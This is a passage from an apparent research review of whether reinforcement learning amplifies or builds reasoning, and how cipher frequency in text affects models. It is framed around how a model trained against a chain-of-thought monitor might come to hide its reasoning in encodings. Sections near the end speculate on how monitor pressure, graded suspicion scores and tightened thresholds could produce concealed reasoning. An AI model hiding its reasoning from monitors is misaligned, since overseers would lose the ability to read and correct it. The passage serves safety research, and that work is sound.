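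The comparison with rejection fine-tuning helps explain how RL found valid shortcuts. Rejection fine-tuning keeps a model's successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them in full. If an attempt reached the right letter partly through an illegal step, the model learned that step too. A model trained this way improved faster than with RL at first but then levelled off, and it kept writing many invalid shortcuts. These were rarer with GRPO, the RL algorithm, because it penalizes steps that appear in failed attempts.

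Abdulsalam and colleagues then varied how strongly the program that generated the pretraining text favoured contractions over expansions. Favouring contractions made them both more frequent and more likely to follow one another in unbroken runs. To separate these effects, the team generated another text with as many contractions as one of the successful versions but in shorter runs.

The model pretrained on that text built far fewer shortcuts during RL and behaved much like a model whose text had not favoured contractions at all. Seeing the same number of contractions scattered through the text was no substitute for practice at carrying out several in a row. If encodings work similarly, counting how often a training corpus mentions a cipher could be misleading. A few documents that reason through a problem in the cipher from start to finish might help a model more than many that define the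 cipher and give a single example.

The main result also held in the logical-circuit experiment, which used Qwen3-4B, a released model with 4 billion weights. Abdulsalam and colleagues replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught the model what each one did. They showed the model how to eliminate one operation at a time, but did not show it the shortcuts they later studied. They then set a limit of 128 tokens, which was too short for the step-by-step method at four of the five difficulty levels.

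Before RL, the model rarely solved problems at these four levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level, from easiest to hardest. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut. The variable names changed between problems, so the model could not have solved them by memorising strings. But the underlying rules of logic are common in its pretraining text, so it may have learned them there, and the disguised names would not remove that knowledge. The experiment with the small model is therefore better evidence that RL can build a procedure absent from the pretraining text, while this one suggests that the effect is not limited to tiny models.

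### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied a related question using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a released model. They taught it 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the string. Each function had a meaningless name, such as "func_16", and the model learned to apply it from the name alone. The researchers then ran RL on problems that applied two functions in succession, and tested the model on combinations of functions it had not seen together during RL.

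Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions, and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. RL on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90%, but accuracy on problems with three or more stayed near zero. Rejection fine-tuning on the two-function problems never exceeded 2.6% accuracy on problems with three functions.

The model's mistakes also changed. Before RL, it ignored that the functions were combined in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. After RL on two-function problems, it never did, and most of its remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

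On problems with five functions, more sampling widened the trained model's lead, from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with around a thousand. That is hard to explain if RL only made existing solutions more frequent. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that pretraining may already have given a large model considerable general skill at combining functions, which RL could have amplified.

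In other experiments, RL did not teach models to combine steps from scratch. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had Qwen and Llama models write short programs that transform coloured grids. RL produced no two-step programs when the models had trained only on single steps. Adding as many as 250 examples that required two steps raised the share of two-step problems solved within 64 attempts from zero to 34%. RL after training on such examples added about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more.

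The choice of examples mattered because a model can learn some two-step examples as a single step. For instance, flipping a grid horizontally and vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 18% of the time with examples that had no such shortcut, and less than 1% of the time with examples that had one.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found much the same in their symbol arithmetic. RL taught the model to solve chains of three to five parts if it had seen two-part examples, and achieved nothing otherwise. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

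One plausible explanation is that the models differed in how often they succeeded before RL. Yuan's model already solved about 5% of three-function problems. If it solved two-function problems at even that rate, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success 56% of the time, so RL would often have a success to reward. After training on single steps, Ma and Anand's models solved at most 2% of two-step problems within 64 attempts, so RL had almost nothing to reward. On this account, the model must sometimes combine the steps correctly before RL, in addition to knowing each one.

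A model can transfer this skill from RL to a new task, but only if it already knows the operations that task requires. After RL on combined string functions, Yuan's model improved from about 17% to 35% on a number puzzle that required three numbers, although it had not been trained on the puzzle with RL. A version that had not first learned the puzzle's basic operations failed completely.

### How much exposure is enough

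Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much pretraining text RL needs. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. The same chain of calculations could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one setting, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations. In another, they saw only two-operation problems, whose number the researchers varied. The researchers then divided RL training equally between the two settings.

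RL did not transfer the model's reasoning to the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations there. In a corpus of this size, 0.1% is about 10 million tokens and 1% is about 100 million.

Of these experiments, this is the closest to a test of whether a model can learn to reason in an unfamiliar vocabulary. The underlying calculations stayed the same, but RL could not switch the model to the new words unless it had already had some practice in them. That practice did not have to include long chains of reasoning. The 1% figure should not be applied to large models, which have far more text to generalise from and may learn a new vocabulary from much less.

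There is also no reason to expect the same threshold for every task. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies models that must determine whether a string of $d$ bits contains an odd number of ones. The pretraining text mixes short solutions with rare long ones that show more of the working. For a simplified model, the paper proves that RL after pretraining learns the task efficiently as long as the share of long solutions is not exponentially small in $d$. For example, a share that shrinks like $1/d^2$ is large enough, but one that shrinks like $1/2^d$ is too small.

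Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems used in RL. They had pretrained their models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL on problems within that range made single attempts more reliable but did not increase the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, increased that share even on problems with 15 to 20 operations. This may explain some of the disagreement over whether RL enables released models to solve problems that their base models cannot, since researchers have often tested them on mathematics that the pretraining text already covers well.

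Many developers add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL, in which the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower and more carefully chosen selection. In Zhang's experiments, dividing a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL gave results about 11% better on the hardest problems than using all of it for RL. Mid-training text should therefore be considered alongside pretraining text as a possible source of encodings. Each mid-training document could matter more than a pretraining document, because there are far fewer of them and they resemble the tasks used in RL.

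A study of chess also found that RL results depended on the earlier training stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, trained them on written reasoning about positions, and then ran RL on puzzles. Models that predicted the games better after pretraining generally solved puzzles better after a given amount of RL, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. These results show how much a model gains from RL, but not which way of reasoning it adopts.

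### From solution formats to encodings

None of these studies monitored the models' reasoning for misbehaviour, and the models had nothing to hide. The nearest case is an additional experiment in which Zhang and colleagues rewarded models for correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers. That reward depended on the written reasoning, but it favoured steps that a program could read and check, whereas pressure to evade a monitor would favour steps that the monitor could not interpret.

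The results still suggest that if a base model already reasons in several codes, RL would select among them much as it selected between Python and prose, and not necessarily settle on the most common one. But in Zhao's experiments, even the formats RL didn't settle on often made up a large share of the base model's answers, so RL had many examples of each to compare. Codes are likely to be much rarer, so RL may never sample some of them.

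A monitor's penalty could also outweigh the differences in accuracy that determined which format the model adopted, so a code could increase the total reward by avoiding that penalty, even if it made the model noticeably less accurate.

A code that the base model never writes in full would have to develop more like the shortcuts in the rewriting task. Those shortcuts left out intermediate steps under pressure from a length limit alone. They were not themselves encodings, since anyone who knew the grammar could check them.

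Some parts of a code are easy to teach. Yuan's 25 functions include a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and a function that replaces vowels with numbers. The model learned to apply such functions in succession, which let it carry out simple layered ciphers. However, it applied them only to strings supplied in the problem, and it explained its work in ordinary English. Reasoning in a cipher is harder, because the model must solve the problem and encode its reasoning at the same time.

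## Comparing released models before and after reinforcement learning

Experiments on small models show that RL can both select among existing habits and build new procedures. Researchers disagree about which it mostly does in larger, released models. They usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after RL and comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If RL adds a new ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve in any feasible number of attempts.

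### Evidence that RL mostly amplifies

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and versions of these models that other groups had trained with RL. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

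The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

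An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves one of them in 60% of attempts and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 30%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the RL model's reasoning. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the RL model's responses had perplexities at the lower end of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled what the base model was most likely to write. Distillation trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, and a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts.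 So training on text added new reasoning patterns where RL did not, but this training came after pretraining.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for amplification inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They trained one autoencoder on the original model and all its RL snapshots, which let them follow each feature through training. RL mainly strengthened features tied to arithmetic signs, formula delimiters and breaks between steps.

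When the team artificially added those features to the original 1.5-billion-weight model, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. RL had raised accuracy regardless of format only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so this short run mostly taught the model to present answers in a form the grader would accept. A further 2,000 steps of training improved the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

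In a related model, Du and colleagues collected 29 grade-school word problems that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they gave the original model 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29. They had counted a problem as wrong before RL if the model failed it when taking the most probable token at every step. When sampled, the original model was already right in 23.5% of single attempts on average. A model with that success rate would fail all 64 attempts less than once in 20 million such sets. These problems therefore cannot show whether RL reaches strategies that the original model uses once in 10,000 attempts.

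### Habits that make RL work

If RL amplifies habits a model already has, two models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$. They ran identical RL on base models of about 3 billion weights from the Qwen and Llama families. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

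The researchers traced the gap to four habits: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. When the researchers first trained Llama on a few examples of these habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after RL. Examples that used the habits but reached wrong answers worked equally well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens didn't help, so extra length alone could not explain the gain.

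The team then changed Llama's pretraining text. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the pages contained the four habits, and used another model to rewrite both groups in the same question-and-reasoning format. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After RL, the version trained on pages rich in the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the version trained on the other pages improved little.

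This is the most direct evidence from released models that text determines what RL can use, because the two versions differed only in the text they were trained on. It also shows that a small amount of text may be enough if the model trains on it just before RL. But these habits are common ways of solving problems, and Llama may have needed only a little training to use them. A model might need much more training to use a code that hardly ever appeared in its earlier training text.

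When Llama's examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of those two habits, that habit survived. Whether RL keeps a behaviour therefore depends partly on what else the model can do. An encoding that would survive in a model with few alternatives might disappear in one that also writes something more useful.

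Even a habit that RL amplifies can become harder to read. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks in words, for instance that a product was too high. Later it mostly listed calculations without comment until one worked.

### Evidence that RL goes further

*ProRL*, published in May 2025, argued that RL can expand a model's abilities if run for long enough. According to Wu and colleagues, the method applies GRPO to a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights and combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model, so that the trained model can keep moving away from its starting point.

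Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models with 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 2,048 per problem on most other benchmarks. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Sampling luck alone should produce roughly equal gains and losses, so the net loss is probably real. But 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics, which fits ProRL's claim that RL helps most where a model has had less practice.

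The team also tested models on a collection of logic puzzles, with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. On hard graph colouring, an earlier ProRL model succeeded in 96% of single attempts and its starting model in 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL still solved more than its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

Some of the starting model's answers to these puzzles failed only because of their format. For example, the automatic checker rejected palindromes that the model wrote with spaces between the letters. ProRL had been trained on the same collection of puzzles and generally followed the expected format. Wu and colleagues made the checker more tolerant before comparing the models, and ProRL still led on the three kinds of puzzle.

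*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case. It introduces DELTA, a set of programming problems designed to test whether RL can teach a model to do something it could not do before. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have appeared in any model's pretraining text. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern of colours.

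The starting model, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each. After two stages of RL, it solved all of them.

### How staged rewards extended the model's reach

Sun and colleagues first tried ordinary GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 for anything else. It failed because every attempt earned 0, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

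They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. A program that sorted some robots correctly now scored higher than one that sorted none, so GRPO could reinforce it. Scores improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test. A program can earn much of the partial credit without using the right strategy, so improving the partial score did not by itself lead to a full solution.

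The successful run used partial credit only as a warm-up, then switched back to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The sampling and weighting of attempts help explain both the long wait and the sudden rise. Each step had 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. If 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeded, a success would appear about once every 13 steps. But a single success among 16 attempts gets a weight of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, in GRPO's update. Each success makes further successes a little more likely, so the success rate can grow imperceptibly for hundreds of steps and then rise very fast. The pass/fail reward also stopped reinforcing programs that passed only some of the tests.

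Easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only some kinds worked. The researchers trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target family. The model reached near-complete success on the target family when the intermediate puzzles involved matching repeated colour patterns, but its success rate stayed low when they treated the colours as binary numbers.

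Even with the warm-up, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. Its partial score rose modestly and then levelled off.

DELTA shows that a model can learn a strategy through RL even if it showed no sign of that strategy in 128 attempts per problem before training. The model already knew how to program, and the prompt explained the invented language and gave an example, so DELTA does not show that the model started without the components of the strategy. RL contributed a way of combining them that worked.

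The rate at which the starting model produced the complete solution is also uncertain. It failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles (128 per puzzle), which is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,300. At that rate, 100 steps of ordinary GRPO would have included about 18 successes. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, so the true rate was probably lower, but these attempts cannot show that it was zero.

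### The decisions that RL changes

Both sides usually compare whole responses. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at individual tokens instead. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated responses with both models together, using the RL model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's and otherwise sampling from the base model.

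The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combined responses were correct 18.4% of the time, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from RL. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the RL model almost always did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. The RL model's later choices mattered more, since accuracy reached only 14.7% when the team kept that opening but used the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement.

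The useful changes were also hard to reproduce with a fixed rule. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by such a rule reduced its accuracy to 4.5%. In successful responses to problems the base model had failed, about three-quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording.

These results count against a simple version of the amplification view, in which RL only makes the base model's most probable responses more probable. Zhang and colleagues tested that version directly with a sampling method that favours responses already probable under the base model. The method improved results on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME, at least with responses limited to 8,192 tokens.

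As the researchers point out, these results do not show that RL created reasoning unavailable to the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model solved 61.4%. The combined method solved 67.5%, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

Combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so they contained roughly 250 choices from the RL model on average. Even if the base model made each of these choices half the time, it would make all 250 with probability $2^{-250}$. The base model can still solve the problem, because many other sequences of words lead to the right answer. But a convention that depends on a particular set of choices could be too improbable for the base model to produce, even if each choice is common on its own.

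### What pass@k can miss

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a high pass@k on these problems can occur without reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read the correct responses to the hardest of the rest. Of the six problems they could judge for each model, they found at least one valid derivation for five from the base model and four from the RL model. On the hardest grade-school problems, they found one for 24 of 25 from the base model and 23 of 25 from the RL model. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's strong results on these math problems, although the samples are small. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full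 set of tests by chance.

Guessing is a greater concern with thousands of attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that with so many attempts, even a rare grader error can affect their results. They also cite research in which an attempt counts as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By that measure, RL shows more benefit.

The result also depends on $k$ and on the algorithm. A small $k$ can make a rare ability look absent. In Yue and colleagues' own runs, the base model solved 69.1% of unseen problems when given 256 attempts at each. Models trained with three of the six RL algorithms they tried solved slightly more, between 69.2% and 69.7%. The model trained with GRPO solved 68.3% after 150 steps and 63.9% after 450.

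A more basic problem for studying encodings is that pass@k counts solved problems regardless of how the model solved them. A model could learn to reason entirely in a private code without any change in its pass@k. Pass@k could also fall even if RL taught the model a new method, because the model could have lost others. To find out whether a base model already uses a code, researchers would have to look for the code in its samples.

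Perplexity comes closer because it concerns the text, but it averages over all the tokens and so can miss a few unusual choices. Suppose an RL model writes a 1,000-token response in which five words carry a private meaning, and the base model would give each of those words a probability of 1 in 1,000 at that position. The five words raise the perplexity of the response by only about 3.5%, even though the base model would almost never produce the code they form.

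Many of these studies use Qwen models, whose pretraining data are undisclosed, so it is again hard to say where an ability came from. Several of the starting models had also been trained further after pretraining. ProRL started from a distilled model, and DELTA and the main sparse autoencoder experiment started from models trained to follow instructions. Comparing such a model before and after the latest round of RL shows what that round added, but not whether the model's earlier abilities came from pretraining.

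Finally, academic runs are short. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, 450 steps with 128 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem come to about 460,000 attempts. Leading developers train larger models on many more tasks, though they rarely publish the number of attempts. A run of a billion attempts could find behaviours about 2,000 times rarer. The effect of longer training varies, however. It reduced coverage in the GRPO runs by Yue and colleagues, but Sun and colleagues would have concluded that RL could not solve their puzzles if they had stopped 400 steps after the warm-up.

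### Which of these a run under monitor pressure resembles

When a model already succeeds sometimes and only complete success is rewarded, RL mainly amplifies what the model can already do. RL can go further when the model almost never succeeds completely but has the component skills, and training gives partial credit or includes closely related, easier tasks. The run must also last long enough for rare successes to accumulate.

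Pressure from a monitor can create either situation. If a model can do the task without writing down an incriminating thought, and already leaves it out in some attempts, RL only has to make that omission more common. Du and colleagues saw a model drop its reasoning even without a monitor. In one run, its responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it learned to write only the answer. It still wrote out full solutions to other problems.

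The situation resembles DELTA when the model needs to write the thought down and the monitor detects every wording the model commonly uses. A graded suspicion score could then work like DELTA's partial credit for passing some of the tests.

DELTA also suggests that such a score might not be enough by itself. Partial credit alone left the model with programs that passed only some of the tests, and a graded monitor might similarly leave a model with partly concealed reasoning. A graded score followed by a strict threshold would be more worrying, and a developer could create that sequence unintentionally by tightening the monitor partway through a run. None of these studies tested this with a monitor, so this is a prediction.

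An encoding would probably still be harder for RL to find than a solution in DELTA. The DELTA prompt explained the language the model had to use, whereas a model trained against a monitor would have to take its encoding from earlier training or invent one. DELTA's puzzles also offered no other way to earn the full reward, while a monitored model may be able to omit the thought or do the task honestly. RL will usually find those options first if they work.

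Practice on an intermediate puzzle of similar difficulty helped only when the puzzle involved a similar skill. For encodings, earlier practice at reasoning with euphemisms, abbreviations or invented terms may therefore matter more than general ability.

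## How often a cipher appears in text, and how well models handle it

The joint proposal's second claim is that pretraining text determines what a model samples. Researchers can test this indirectly with simple ciphers, even on released models whose pretraining text is undisclosed. They can count how often each cipher appears in public web text, then check whether models handle common ciphers better than rare ones of similar difficulty.

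### Common and rare shifts

A shift cipher, also called a Caesar cipher, moves every letter the same distance along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and moving each letter back three places recovers the word. The alphabet wraps around from Z to A, so there are 25 possible shifts. The same procedure decodes all of them, so a person who can decode a shift of 3 can also decode a shift of 4.

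Some shifts are much more common online than others. Forum members use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so tutorials often do too, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for a quick illustration. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that these were the three most common shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text. A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

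They then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to decode 100 ordinary news sentences at each of the 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and at least 50% at 13, but less than 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. Difficulty cannot explain the drop at 2, since moving a letter two places is no harder than moving it three. GPT-4's wrong answers could still be fluent English. At a shift of 8, it decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent."

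The web counts predicted which shifts GPT-4 could decode, but not which it decoded best. A shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better at 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4. They also note that shifts of 1 and 3 mostly appear in explanations of ciphers, while 13 mostly appears in forum posts. An explanation usually shows the original text next to the encoded version, but someone posting an encoded spoiler has little reason to include the original. If this difference explains the result, a few worked examples may teach a model more than many encoded messages without their originals. Similarly, unbroken runs of steps helped more than scattered ones in Abdulsalam's rewriting task.

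Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", but its variants differ on words that begin with a vowel, adding "way", "ay", "yay" or "hay". GPT-4 was more accurate at translating English into the more common variants, with accuracy ranging from 23% to 42%. When it translated back into English, accuracy did not differ significantly between variants. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier than producing one. Encoded reasoning requires a model to produce the code, so tests that only measure decoding may understate the effect of frequency.

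### Memorised and step-by-step decoding

GPT-4 gave those answers without writing out any steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. GPT-4's accuracy had been zero for most shifts, and this raised its average to 32%.

Accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered as it approached 25. This would be expected if each place moved adds a chance of error and the model can move letters in either direction, since 25 places back is the same as one place forward. So the shifts are not quite equally hard for a model that works step by step. Accuracy also depended heavily on the answer, with GPT-4 scoring 70% when the decoded string was a common word and 26% when it was an improbable string such as "xcbrouw".

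However, accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which requires the most steps if the model takes the shorter way around the alphabet. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the jump to memorisation, but part of it may have another cause. They found that GPT-4 sometimes moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction, which at a shift of 13 still gives the correct letter.

The cases in which GPT-4's written steps were wrong are better evidence of memorisation. With improbable strings at a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote faulty steps for 84 out of 100 strings but still gave the right answer for 19 of those 84. At a shift of 4, it gave the right answer after faulty steps for only 1 string out of 79. GPT-4 could hardly have guessed such improbable strings, so at a shift of 13 it probably had another way to decode them that didn't depend on the written steps.

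In general, though, GPT-4 needed those steps. When the researchers told it to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy returned to about what it had been without steps.

The models usually output the most probable token at each step. Sampling from GPT-4's full probability distribution instead reduced its accuracy at a shift of 13 from 30% to below 1%. RL relies on random sampling, so a decoding score obtained without it can greatly overstate how often a model would use a cipher correctly during training.

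### A model trained to reason with RL

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, large-scale RL taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 several of their earlier tests.

On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. This difference comes from how probable the message is, not how common the cipher is. The test covered only decoding, but the result suggests that a model reasoning in a cipher might make the most mistakes where its reasoning is most unusual.

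McCoy and colleagues measured the effect of a cipher's frequency by comparing a shift of 13 with a shift of 12, which is less than a hundredth as common online. o1 did about equally well at both on the most probable sentences, but better at 13 on less probable ones. It also used far more tokens at 12, even on a set of messages where its accuracy was nearly the same for both shifts.

Longer reasoning can therefore make up for a lack of familiarity. But if training limits or penalises length, a common cipher keeps an advantage because it needs fewer tokens, even when the model can decode a rare one just as accurately. The comparison doesn't show that RL narrowed the gap, because o1 may differ from earlier models in many other ways and the researchers had no pre-RL version of it.

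### How far the gap has closed

These results are now history, and later tests show a much smaller effect of frequency on decoding. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on 25 short English texts at several shifts:

| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Encoding | 64% | 0% | 0% |

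GPT-4o still did best at Caesar's shift, but it could decode the others most of the time. It did worse at encoding, perhaps partly because it wrote out the letter substitutions when it decoded but gave only the final answer when it encoded. In another test, Musawi and Lu had the model write a lookup table of letter substitutions before its answer. Its tables were correct, but it got only 10% of the English texts right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9, counting encoding and decoding together.

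*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) contains the broadest test of the 25 shifts. It tested 18 models on 25 common seven-letter words at each shift, 625 in all. With a simple instruction to work step by step, the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 44% and GPT-4o scored 80%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 98.4% at its highest effort setting.

That last figure amounts to 10 errors in 625 words, so the frequency of a shift could have had almost no effect on accuracy. Even if all 10 errors fell among the 22 less common shifts, o3-mini would have decoded 98.2% of the words in those shifts. More reasoning again helped, since the same model scored 93.6% at its lowest reasoning setting.

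Better instructions also closed some of the gap in weaker models. Chen, Huang and Chen had each model write a general procedure from three sample questions and then follow it. This raised Llama's score from 44% to 61%. Among the largest models they compared, the gains were greater at the less common shifts. They suggest the procedure helped by spelling out what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. So a model may fail at a rare shift because it doesn't apply a procedure it could easily state.

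The newer results are limited because this test used common words, and o1 had also shown little difference between shifts until the answers became less probable. There appears to be no similar test of current models on improbable text at all 25 shifts. Still, o3-mini is nearly two years old, and current models are unlikely to do worse on the same words.

Results on other ciphers show that frequency in text is not the only influence on how well models decode them. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave models three encoded messages with their solutions and asked them to work out the rule and decode a fourth. OpenAI's o1 scored 60% at a shift of 13 but 79% on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. No model scored above 8% on the Vigenère cipher, which is well known but uses a keyword to change the substitution from letter to letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58% on a cipher that the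 researchers had designed themselves and that it had probably never read about.

Applying a rule is still very different from discovering one. *Rashid* (2026), which uses ciphers to study how models learn new languages from a prompt, asked GPT-5.1 to decode text in which an arbitrary substitution disguised an unnamed language. The prompt included examples and word meanings, but the model's reconstructions were close to random. This shows that models' skill with ciphers does not extend to every code, though it is little evidence about whether a model could use a code it already knows.

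### Competence and tendency

The newer results on decoding short, ordinary messages contradict the version of the claim about text that says models can use only codes they have read often. Models may have learned general skills from text, such as knowing the alphabet and following a rule, but they no longer need many examples of a particular shift.

The joint proposal depends on something else, however, which is how often a model writes in a code when nobody has asked it to. That is a tendency, and decoding tests measure competence. Let $t$ be the chance that a model begins to reason in a certain code, and $c$ the chance that it then reasons correctly. RL can find a successful attempt in that code at a rate of

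$$t \times c.$$

Suppose $c$ matched GPT-4's decoding scores, 50% for a common shift and 2% for a rare one. Each attempt in the common code would then be 25 times as likely to succeed. If $c$ rises to 98% for both, that advantage disappears. But if the model still starts reasoning in the common code 10,000 times as often, it will also have 10,000 times as many successful attempts in that code. Pretraining text could therefore still determine which code RL finds, even if the model is equally good at all of them.

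Even so, if a model handled rare and common ciphers equally well, pretraining text would have less influence on which encoding reinforcement learning finds under pressure from a monitor, because a rare code that escapes the monitor would usually work the first time the model sampled it.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) came closest to measuring models' tendencies. They showed three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. No answer was better than any other for a random string, so the probabilities a model gave to the 26 options (including no shift) revealed its default preference.

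All three models favoured some shifts over others. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 put most of its probability on a single shift, which the researchers tentatively link to the shift of 3 that Caesar used. The smaller Gemma model also favoured low shifts, while Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and put more of it on high shifts.

This supports the idea that models have default preferences among codes they could in principle use equally well. But web frequency alone probably doesn't set those preferences, since we would then expect every model to strongly prefer a shift of 13, and the Gemma models leaned towards low shifts. Identifying the cipher used in a string is also a different task from choosing a cipher to write in.

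An informal test suggests that a shift of 13 can be a default too. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026), three models decoded a message with a shift of 13 although the prompt didn't name the cipher. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek identified 13 as a likely shift and tried it first. This evidence is only anecdotal because the test used one message and no other shifts for comparison.

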